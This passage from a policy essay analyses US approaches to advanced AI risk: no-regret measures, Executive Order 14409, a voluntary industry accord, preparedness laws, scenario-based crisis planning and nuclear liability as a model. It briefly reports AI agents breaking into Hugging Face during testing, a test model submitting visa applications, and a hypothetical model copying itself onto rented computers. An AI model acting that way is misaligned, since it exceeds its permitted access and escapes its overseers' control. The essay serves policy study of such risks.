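Rubin's test is slightly looser than the no-regret test, because he also accepts measures with minor drawbacks. His climate comparison is weaker than it looks, because a wind farm reduces the emissions that cause warming, whereas retraining workers has no effect on how fast machines improve or whether people can control them. Retraining may also fail in the case Rubin fears, since machines that make most workers unemployable could take over many service jobs too. Education for leisure would be more useful then, but a taxpayer who considers the Singularity science fiction may not think it worth paying for now.

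The table applies the no-regret test to a wider range of measures. The judgments are rough, and someone who expects more from ordinary AI regulation would answer differently in the fourth row.

| Measure | Benefit if strong AI never arrives | No-regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for government and hospital computers | Fewer ordinary break-ins | Probably |
| Research on making AI reliable | Safer ordinary software | Probably |
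| Job retraining | Some unemployed people find work | Only if the training is good |
| Government approval before each frontier model's release | Officials catch some defects, but useful products arrive later | Doubtful |
| Power to shut down AI systems in an emergency | Small, unless weaker systems also cause emergencies | Probably not |
| Ban on developing artificial superintelligence | None, and the ban may stop useful research close to the line | No |

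Most of the measures that fail the no-regret test are meant to keep the most capable systems under human control. A legislator who accepts only no-regret measures will reject these without estimating how likely strong AI is, even if they would do more good than harm on average.

### When it pays to wait

A government can wait for a warning before adopting the more expensive measures, which saves their cost if the danger never appears.

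Suppose a harm of 100 units has a 30% chance of happening, and a law costing 15 units would prevent 90% of it. Passing the law now prevents 0.3 × 90 = 27 units of harm on average, for a net gain of 12. If the government waits instead, it passes the law only if it gets a timely warning that the harm is coming, and then gains 90 − 15 = 75. If the harm is coming, a warning arrives in time with probability q, so the average gain from waiting is 0.3 × q × 75 = 22.5q. Waiting is better if this exceeds 12, which requires q to be above about 0.53, or slightly more than an even chance of a timely warning.

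The answer changes a good deal with the probability of the harm:

| Probability of the harm | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | 7.5q | Any value will do |
| 20% | 3 | 15q | 0.20 |
| 30% | 12 | 22.5q | 0.53 |
| 60% | 39 | 45q | 0.87 |

If the officials of 2016 were right that the danger was remote, they were right to wait, even with poor warning. The more likely the danger becomes, the better the warning must be to justify waiting.

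The example also favours waiting in two ways. First, it leaves out false alarms. If one in five of the cases where no harm is coming also produces a warning, the government wastes 2.1 units on average, and q must exceed 0.63 for waiting to be better. Second, it assumes that a late law costs no more than an early one and works as well, which Collingridge's dilemma gives reason to doubt. If a late law costs 45, q must exceed 0.89. If it still costs 15 but prevents only 45% of the harm, waiting gains at most 9, and the government should act now however reliable the warning is.

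A legislature can improve its chances by passing a law early that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. This postpones most of the burden and avoids the need to draft and debate a bill during an emergency.

### The milestones of 2016

For its own warning system the Council recommended that officials look out for milestones, achievements that might show General AI was getting closer. It had asked researchers what these would be and received three kinds of answer:

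- A single system handles broader and less structured tasks. One example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- One method replaces several that had each suited a different use.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem. The one they named most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

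The Council wanted its AI subcommittee to track these milestones, revise the list as expert opinion changed, and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to follow progress abroad, and companies to tell officials when a milestone was likely soon.

The plan was cheap and sensible, but it had two weaknesses as a way to get a timely warning. First, the Council attached no consequence to any milestone. Chatbots now translate between all those languages and write Russian verse, but no legal duty followed. Second, the plan relied on companies to be open. Most leading laboratories published their findings in 2016, but the Council foresaw that competition might make them more secretive and progress harder to follow.

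The Council had good reason to prefer monitoring to prediction. It cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, and another that covered 95 predictions about AI, most of them that General AI would arrive within 20 years. It took this record as a warning against excessive optimism. But a forecast that strong AI will not arrive within 20 years is just as long-range, and deserves the same suspicion.

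### Executive Order 14409

Ten years later, the argument that strong AI was remote had become much less convincing, but the federal government still preferred not to impose rules on those developing it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He credited America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

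Much of the order consists of no-regret measures, which are useful against human hackers as well as AI. Trump gave officials 30 days to prioritise defending military and civilian government computers. They also had to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and distribute fixes.

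Under the order's provisions on frontier models, agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then choose to let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. Trump added a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

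In the waiting example's terms, the early look is meant to raise q. It could do so for cyberattacks, because officials would learn what a model can do before most people can use it. But the threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at designing pathogens would fall below it. Developers can also decline to take part. And a check before release comes too late for harm that occurs in testing, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

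Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the order as an important step, and that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, gave it a qualified welcome. Smaller laboratories were less happy in August, when officials met leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish those rules. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass the tests. It also prevents voters and most researchers from judging whether the threshold is in the right place.

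### Why the President refused stronger rules

Trump's other main argument was about competition, particularly with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and he added that there would probably be no second place. He also rejects the fear that AI could escape human control, and maintains that nobody can put the brakes on its development, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

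The competition argument is strongest if the first country to build strong AI keeps its lead and can control the system. Broughel's worry about helping a less careful rival is then serious. If nobody can control such a system, it matters much less who builds it first. So the President's case for restraint also depends on a prediction about how strong AI will arrive, and a more specific one than the Council made in 2016. The Council needed only to be right that strong AI was a long way off.

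### The accord and what followed

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safeguards in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

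The title uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, not artificial superintelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopts that usage, a future statute on "super intelligence" could apply to a spam filter unless its drafters define the term more narrowly.

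The companies promised four layers of safeguards, but the accord set no dates for them. They agreed on dates when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Safeguard in the accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
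| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' findings and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law later. A company that missed a deadline or left the accord would damage its reputation but face no penalty under the accord. The first deadlines were four weeks away when the companies accepted them, so there is no record yet of whether they comply.

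The auditing arrangements are the most doubtful part. Business Standard notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it, and two companies could both pass after very different examinations. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, which gives her a commercial interest in the question, but the problem is real. It also weakens the scheme of competing private auditors that Kolt favours.

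The auditors' findings also go to the company's board. Legislators waiting for evidence before deciding on a law would want to see those findings, but the accord as published does not promise them access. The accord may make the models safer and still add little to Congress's chances of being warned in time.

The administration has begun to collect some information itself. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). After that incident, the task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report such incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility"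 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the President's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. Gold (2026) explained in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has 120 days to decide how the government should respond to AI's rapid development. This gives it until mid-February 2027. These areas go beyond the cyber threshold in the June order. Incident reports could give the government the early warning that the accord's private audits do not.

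### The case for restraint

Defenders of restraint can point to the harm that delay would cause. The Council estimated that smart vehicles alone might save hundreds of thousands of lives a year worldwide. If the true figure is 200,000, a law that delayed them by one year would lead to that many deaths, or one for every 40,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the law would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by more than one in 40,000 to save more lives than the delay took. A well-designed law against a 5% risk could easily do that, but a badly designed one might cause the 200,000 deaths without reducing the risk.

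By not legislating in 2016, the country also avoided a law written for the wrong machines. Much of the Council's discussion of safety came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose running example was a robot that cleans houses. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its vision so that it couldn't find any mess. A statute about household robots would have done little about AI agents that break into computers. But both kinds of machine can satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, which is the general problem the paper describes, and research on that problem has remained useful as the technology changed. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, signed the accord ten years later as head of Anthropic.

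A voluntary accord is quick to agree and easy to revise, and it leaves Congress free to legislate once people have seen which safeguards work. States can still pass their own laws in the meantime, unless Congress overrides them. These advantages matter when nobody knows which rules to write. They are worth less if a company breaks its promises when they become expensive to keep, since that is also when the public would most need them.

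The Council's favourite example, drone regulation, shows another way to learn before making permanent rules. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed widespread non-recreational flights by small drones for the first time. It limited them to daylight and to a height of 400 feet, required a licensed operator to keep the drone in sight, and prohibited flights over people. It planned to relax these limits as experience showed how to do so safely, so it did not need to predict how people would use drones in 2026. The accord instead begins with voluntary promises, and strict rules would follow only if later evidence justified them. Starting with strict rules is easier for drones, because the first accidents are small and a regulator can learn from them. It would do far more harm with frontier models, which millions of people already use, but starting too leniently could do even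 more.

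## Preparing the government: the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

A legislature can also prepare the government for a disaster without placing any duty on AI companies. Congress did this in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing the worst dangers facing humanity and planning how to keep Americans alive if one of them strikes.

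The Act's definitions, in the U.S. Code, are broad. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk is the potential for human extinction. The Act's examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies", which covers AI without naming it.

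The Secretary must send Congress a report within a year of the Act becoming law and every ten years after that. Each report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years. Where experts can credibly do so, it must also estimate the probability and consequences of each major threat, the two inputs to an expected-loss calculation. The report must also forecast whether the risk will rise over the next decade, recommend legislation where appropriate, and list all potential threats, even very unlikely ones.

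The ten-year interval between reports suits supervolcanoes better than AI. The second report is due in December 2033, so if Hassabis is right and strong AI arrives in 2028 or 2029, it will come between the first report and the second. Congress left officials a way to correct this, because each report must propose how the government could assess the risks continually.

### Planning for the aftermath

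The Act also requires a strategy for looking after civilians. Officials must add it as an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, for example, covers their work after an incident that requires several agencies to respond.

The U.S. Code requires the planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can give little help at home because they are fighting or otherwise unable to. The strategy must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs in these conditions, work with relief charities and foreign allies, and warn the public when danger is rising.

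These assumptions describe the damage without specifying its cause. A city that has lost its electricity and water needs much the same supplies whether the cause was a war, a volcano or an AI system that attacked the grid. The planners don't have to predict how strong AI will arrive, so the impracticality argument has little force against this part of the Act. But such a plan wouldn't help to prevent the attack, regain control of the system or avert extinction.

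FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and a report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise. The Act sets no deadline for the annex itself, so if officials never finished it, neither the exercise nor the report would come due.

Congress also put the work at a lower level of government than the bill's sponsors first proposed. The introduced version assigned the assessment to the President, supported by a committee that the President's representative would co-chair. The enacted law assigns it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who receives no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. Unlike a President, the Secretary cannot order the Pentagon or the Department of Energy to cooperate.

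### What the first assessment said about AI

Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organisation, to support the assessment. RAND (2024) studied AI and the five natural, military and environmental dangers that Congress had listed. Because Congress had used the vague phrase "emerging technologies", legislators did not have to decide in 2022 which technology would matter most, and officials could decide later.

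RAND considered five kinds of catastrophe to which AI might contribute:

- nuclear war
- pandemics
- environmental damage
- disruption of social, economic and governmental systems and critical infrastructure
- the disempowerment of humans worldwide.

It also discussed how hard it can be to detect and correct AI's errors, and how uncertain the size and timing of the risk are. Overall, it found that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, though not because of asteroids or supervolcanoes.

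The first three items on that list would be dangerous even without AI. Vaccine factories and safeguards on nuclear weapons are worth having anyway, and AI makes them more valuable. But emergency planners have no earlier version of human disempowerment to learn from.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Three years after the Act, Congress addressed AGI by name. In December 2025, House and Senate negotiators added a requirement for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI to the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full provision under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its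 members include the second-in-command of each armed service.

The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain, and study what America's adversaries are doing. It must also develop a strategy for keeping appropriate human decision-making when the armed forces use AI, and assess whether commanders could override the AI.

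Congress did not define AGI in this provision. The omission does little harm because no company's rights depend on the term, but it would be a serious fault in a law that banned AGI or required a licence for it.

| Date | What the law requires | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | The Pentagon sets up the committee | No public confirmation by 30 June 2026 |
| Every three months | The committee meets | No public sign of a first meeting by 30 June 2026 |
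| 31 January 2027 | Report to Congress, with a public unclassified part | Still ahead in December 2026 |
| 31 December 2027 | The committee ends | Still ahead in December 2026 |

The June information comes from *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), which also notes that the Pentagon has no duty to announce that it has set up the committee. The Pentagon's silence is therefore weak evidence that it missed the deadline, but without an announcement, voters and most researchers can't check whether it did.

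Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could spur action, as similar panels did at the Pentagon on software modernisation and autonomous systems, or could mainly signal to Congress that somebody is paying attention, as other panels have. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, its members already have demanding jobs, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. The members might leave the work to subordinates, who would write an adequate report and put off the harder disagreements.

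Individual legislators can make that less likely by asking questions. On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China and requested a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed making AGI preparedness a duty of the Pentagon's chief AI office, which, unlike the committee Banks wrote about, does not close at the end of 2027.

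### Britain's influenza plan

An emergency plan may not suit the emergency that occurs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites Britain before COVID-19 as a warning. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The paper says the response to COVID-19 was ineffective because the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

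This example gives some support to the impracticality argument, since the government concentrated on the scenario it considered most likely and a different one occurred. But giving up on pandemic planning would have left Britain no better prepared. An official review recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios and looking more closely at how they affect one another.

The rules of Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the register, also exclude emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The American Act, by contrast, requires its list of threats to include even very unlikely ones.

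The two-year horizon is a more serious obstacle for AI than the likelihood floor. The 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, spread over a century, is about one in 2,000 per year, or 50 times the floor. Even the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is roughly one in 20,000 per year, which is still above the floor. But if it takes five years to train specialists and build secure communications, a government that waits until a danger is two years away will start three years too late.

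### Planning without a forecast

Most governments rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. This ranking may be little better than a guess under deep uncertainty. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, starts from the available measures instead. Analysts test each measure against many possible futures and prefer the measures that do acceptably well in most of them. They then revise the plan when agreed signs appear. A flood planner might build a dyke with foundations strong enough for a higher wall, and decide in advance what sea level would justify raising the wall.

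Mengesha and colleagues adapt this method to AI, asking what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They call each ability a capability and describe it as an action applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means cutting off access to a system that people are already using.

To choose scenarios, they divide each of four classes of crisis along three yes-or-no axes, which gives eight combinations per class. When several scenarios fit the same combination, they keep the most severe.

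| Class of crisis | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated? | Is the harm tangible? | Has the AI improved itself recursively? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Is access concentrated? |
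| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is access concentrated? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

The third axis for loss of control is whether Good's intelligence explosion occurs, yes or no. The grid has a place for both answers, so a planner using it doesn't have to decide whether the Singularity will happen. The grid is meant to cover varied scenarios instead of likely ones, and to make any bias visible. American planners once worked from 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so their list of needed capabilities leaned heavily towards terrorism.

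The next step is to rate every capability in every scenario. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?

They then score the capability's effectiveness (E) and harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. An effectiveness of 1 means the outcome is indistinguishable from doing nothing, and 3 means the capability changes the course of the crisis. A side-effects score of 1 means the harm is only financial and operational, and 3 means it lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger. Each scenario also has a severity score (S), from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for an existential one.

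Suppose a company's unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. A rater assessing the "contain" capability would ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud provider to switch the computers off. These questions have definite answers today, even if nobody can say how likely such an escape is.

The last step is to apply a decision rule, which reflects what a government cares about most. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's conditions.

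| Rule | Conditions | What the government wants |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Some help without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Some help at financial and operational cost only |
| Load-bearing | N, E ≥ 2 | Help that nothing else can replace |
| Worst-case | N, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, in existential crises only |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | The power to change the outcome |

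In an invented case with four scenarios, the choice of rule changes which measure wins. Naming a lead agency helps a little in all four, scoring E = 2 and X = 1 each time. Cutting off a model scores E = 3 and X = 2 in one scenario, E = 2 and X = 3 in another, and is irrelevant in the other two. The lead agency wins by 100% to 25% under the no-regret rule, but the cut-off wins by 25% to zero under the decisive-only rule.

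"No-regret" has a weaker meaning here than in economics, because every scenario in the grid is a crisis. A capability can score 100% and still be a waste of money if no crisis occurs. The side-effects score also doesn't distinguish cheap capabilities from expensive ones if neither harms anyone else, so a finance ministry would still have to compare their costs.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities they had identified, and the rankings stayed similar under most of the rules. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries almost always ranked first or close to it. If that result holds, a government could begin with those two before deciding how much risk to accept or which scenario is most likely.

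The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met its conditions in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed systems met them in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Good coordination helped in almost every scenario but was rarely enough to end the crisis.

The third premise of the impracticality argument is that each scenario needs a different law. The pilot suggests this is largely false for coordination, since the same arrangements help with a cyberattack and an engineered disease. The premise is closer to true for the measures that stop a crisis, which matter a great deal but only in a few scenarios.

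The results are only a first indication. The researchers did the rating themselves, and no capability had more than two ratings, so the results depend on the judgment of a handful of people. They say they consider the specific ranking tentative. A complete exercise would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations. With five judgments for each combination, every rater would have to make 9,100 judgments.

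The agreement between the rules is also less surprising because they overlap. Any capability that meets the do-no-harm conditions also meets the no-regret conditions, and any that meets the worst-case conditions also meets the load-bearing ones. An effectiveness of 2 is enough under four of the five rules, and the only rule that requires a 3 produced the different ranking. A fairer test would include rules that differ more, such as one that factors in each capability's cost.

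The ranking also depends on the choice of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues weight every scenario equally, which avoids having to forecast. But if a researcher split one cyberattack scenario into three similar ones, capabilities useful against cyberattacks would rise in the ranking even though nothing in the world had changed.

The findings about readiness are more worrying. The raters judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what a crisis required and what a competent government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. In an AI crisis involving biology or cyberattacks, governments could draw on existing public health agencies and cybersecurity teams.

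Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If each of the 12 works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all 12 work only 54% of the time. Unlike the safeguards in Kolt's portfolio, these capabilities depend on one another, so a government that builds six of the 12 may gain almost nothing.

### Reasons to prepare for believers and doubters

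Preparation appeals to people with very different expectations of AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions quickly, for instance about new weapons of mass destruction or leaders who use AI to become dictators.

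MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't always leave these problems to future AI systems, even if those systems will be better at solving them, because some challenges will arrive before AI can help and some opportunities will close early. For example, a constitutional limit on the military use of AI is easier to pass before a president commands an army of machines than afterwards. If a century of progress did take ten years, all of it would happen between two consecutive reports under the 2022 Act.

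Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anything of the kind will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They still want governments to prepare by building resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For example, a hospital that can work without its computers for a week is safer from criminals, software errors and hostile AI.

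The two positions support many of the same first steps, including better information and more expertise in government. They disagree about limiting how many people can build or run powerful AI. Such limits make sense if one escaped system could end human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think they make society more fragile, because everybody then depends on a few companies whose safeguards might fail. The doubters' case for preparing therefore supports coordination and recovery much better than containment, which was the capability most often decisive in the pilot.

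### Do plans matter without powers or money?

Critics of preparedness laws can fairly say that writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. The 2022 Act gives the Secretary no power over AI companies, and the Steering Committee has no budget. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, has the same weakness. One of its four main aims is "assurance", which means ensuring that military AI is reliable and controllable. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, found that the memorandum names no office to do this work and directs no funding to it, while requiring the armed forces to deploy new models within a month.

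The requirements to move quickly are more definite than those to take care. Basumallik and colleagues report that Congress gave a separate Pentagon team until June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing AI models. Assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. A model released in December 2026 could be in military use a year before those assessments are due. However, Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

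The Super Intelligence Force raises similar doubts. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, helps to lead it. His office also has a seat on the Steering Committee, which could help the two bodies share what they learn. But Senator Warner complained that nobody knew what authority the task force's leader would have, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the strategy, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

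The objection is right about what a plan can achieve by itself, but some useful preparations need neither new powers nor much money. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which officials already have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. Governments built such networks in a hurry during the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Containment is different because an agency needs legal authority to compel a company to switch off a model. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 concerns that authority.

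A plan can also make a later law more useful. Suppose a plan alone would prevent 2% of the losses in a crisis, a shutdown power alone 20%, and both together 40%, because officials with a plan would know when and how to use the power. Suppose also that Congress has a 30% chance of granting the power in time, with or without a plan. Without a plan, the expected reduction in losses is 0.3 × 20% = 6%. With a plan, it is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%.

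A plan could still do harm by making legislators complacent. In this example, it would do more harm than good only if it cut the chance of a law from 30% to below about 10.5%. That might happen if Congress treated a committee as a substitute for action, the danger Basumallik and colleagues describe. It is less likely if the planners tell Congress what they lack.

Under the 2022 Act, the Secretary must recommend any additional authorities that agencies should have to carry out the civilian strategy. The Steering Committee's strategy must set out broad requirements for funding, personnel and infrastructure, and the public part of its report could show voters what the Pentagon believes it needs. Congress could then decide whether to fund a specific request.

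## Making developers pay for harm: the Price-Anderson Act and proposals for AI liability

A legislature can also make companies pay for the harm they cause and leave them to work out how to prevent it. Congress did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when nobody could say how likely a serious reactor accident was. Some legal scholars now propose similar laws for AI.

### Insuring reactors with no record of accidents

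In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build power reactors, but many companies wouldn't build them without insurance against a catastrophe. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a history of the Act's origins, describes the utility executive Philip Sporn's 1956 testimony to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Sporn said that companies would learn how dangerous reactors were by running them, but couldn't run them until somebody guaranteed to pay the claims from a major accident.

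Insurers formed three pools that together offered $60–65 million of cover for each reactor installation. Other American industries had never been able to get more than $15 million.

The committee also asked for an estimate of the worst case. Brookhaven National Laboratory made the calculations for the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually known as WASH-740. According to a later summary in *Time*, it found that an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

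If a major accident did $7 billion of property damage and had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the expected damage was $7,000 a year for each reactor. In the mid-1960s a contractor used the limited operating data to estimate that the chance was at most one in 500 for each year of operation. At that upper limit, the expected damage would be $14 million a year, or 2,000 times as much. Another estimate put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. According to Wellock, the Commission's regulatory staff considered these estimates useless.

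Congress legislated without settling the question. Operators of large reactors had to carry the $60 million of liability insurance then available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Nobody was liable for damage above the combined $560 million, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The joint committee's executive director, James Ramey, had proposed the $500 million as a compromise between companies that wanted unlimited indemnity and members of Congress who wanted no government programme. The $560 million would have covered 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

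According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to make sure there was money for victims and because it feared that the cost of insuring against unlimited claims would stop the nuclear industry from developing.

### From government money to a common pool

In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal indemnity with the industry's own money. If an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors now share the excess. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments "retrospective premiums" because the owners pay them only after an accident. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which raised the industry's own coverage above $560 million and effectively ended the indemnity for large reactors.

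The current figures below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025).

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First payer | Private insurers, $60 million | Private insurers, $500 million per site |
| Second payer | Federal government, $500 million | Owners of 95 reactors, about $158 million each, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge if that is not enough | None | Up to 5% more from each owner, or $0.75 billion |
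| Total | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

If an accident costs more than the total, Congress has promised to consider further relief. The Act now runs until the end of 2065.

The largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the worst nuclear accident in American history. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Private insurance alone covered the total cost of about $71 million, which included $42 million in claims and $29 million in expenses.

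The scheme paid quickly after Three Mile Island, but that accident was too small to show whether the scheme could pay for a catastrophe. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion. Today's American pool would cover about 8% of that, the same share that the original cap would have covered in WASH-740's worst case.

### Does the cap subsidise risk?

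Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Suppose a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $200 billion. The expected loss is $2 million a year, but the industry would bear only about $163,000 of it. Victims or taxpayers would bear the rest, so electricity from the reactor would look cheaper than it is.

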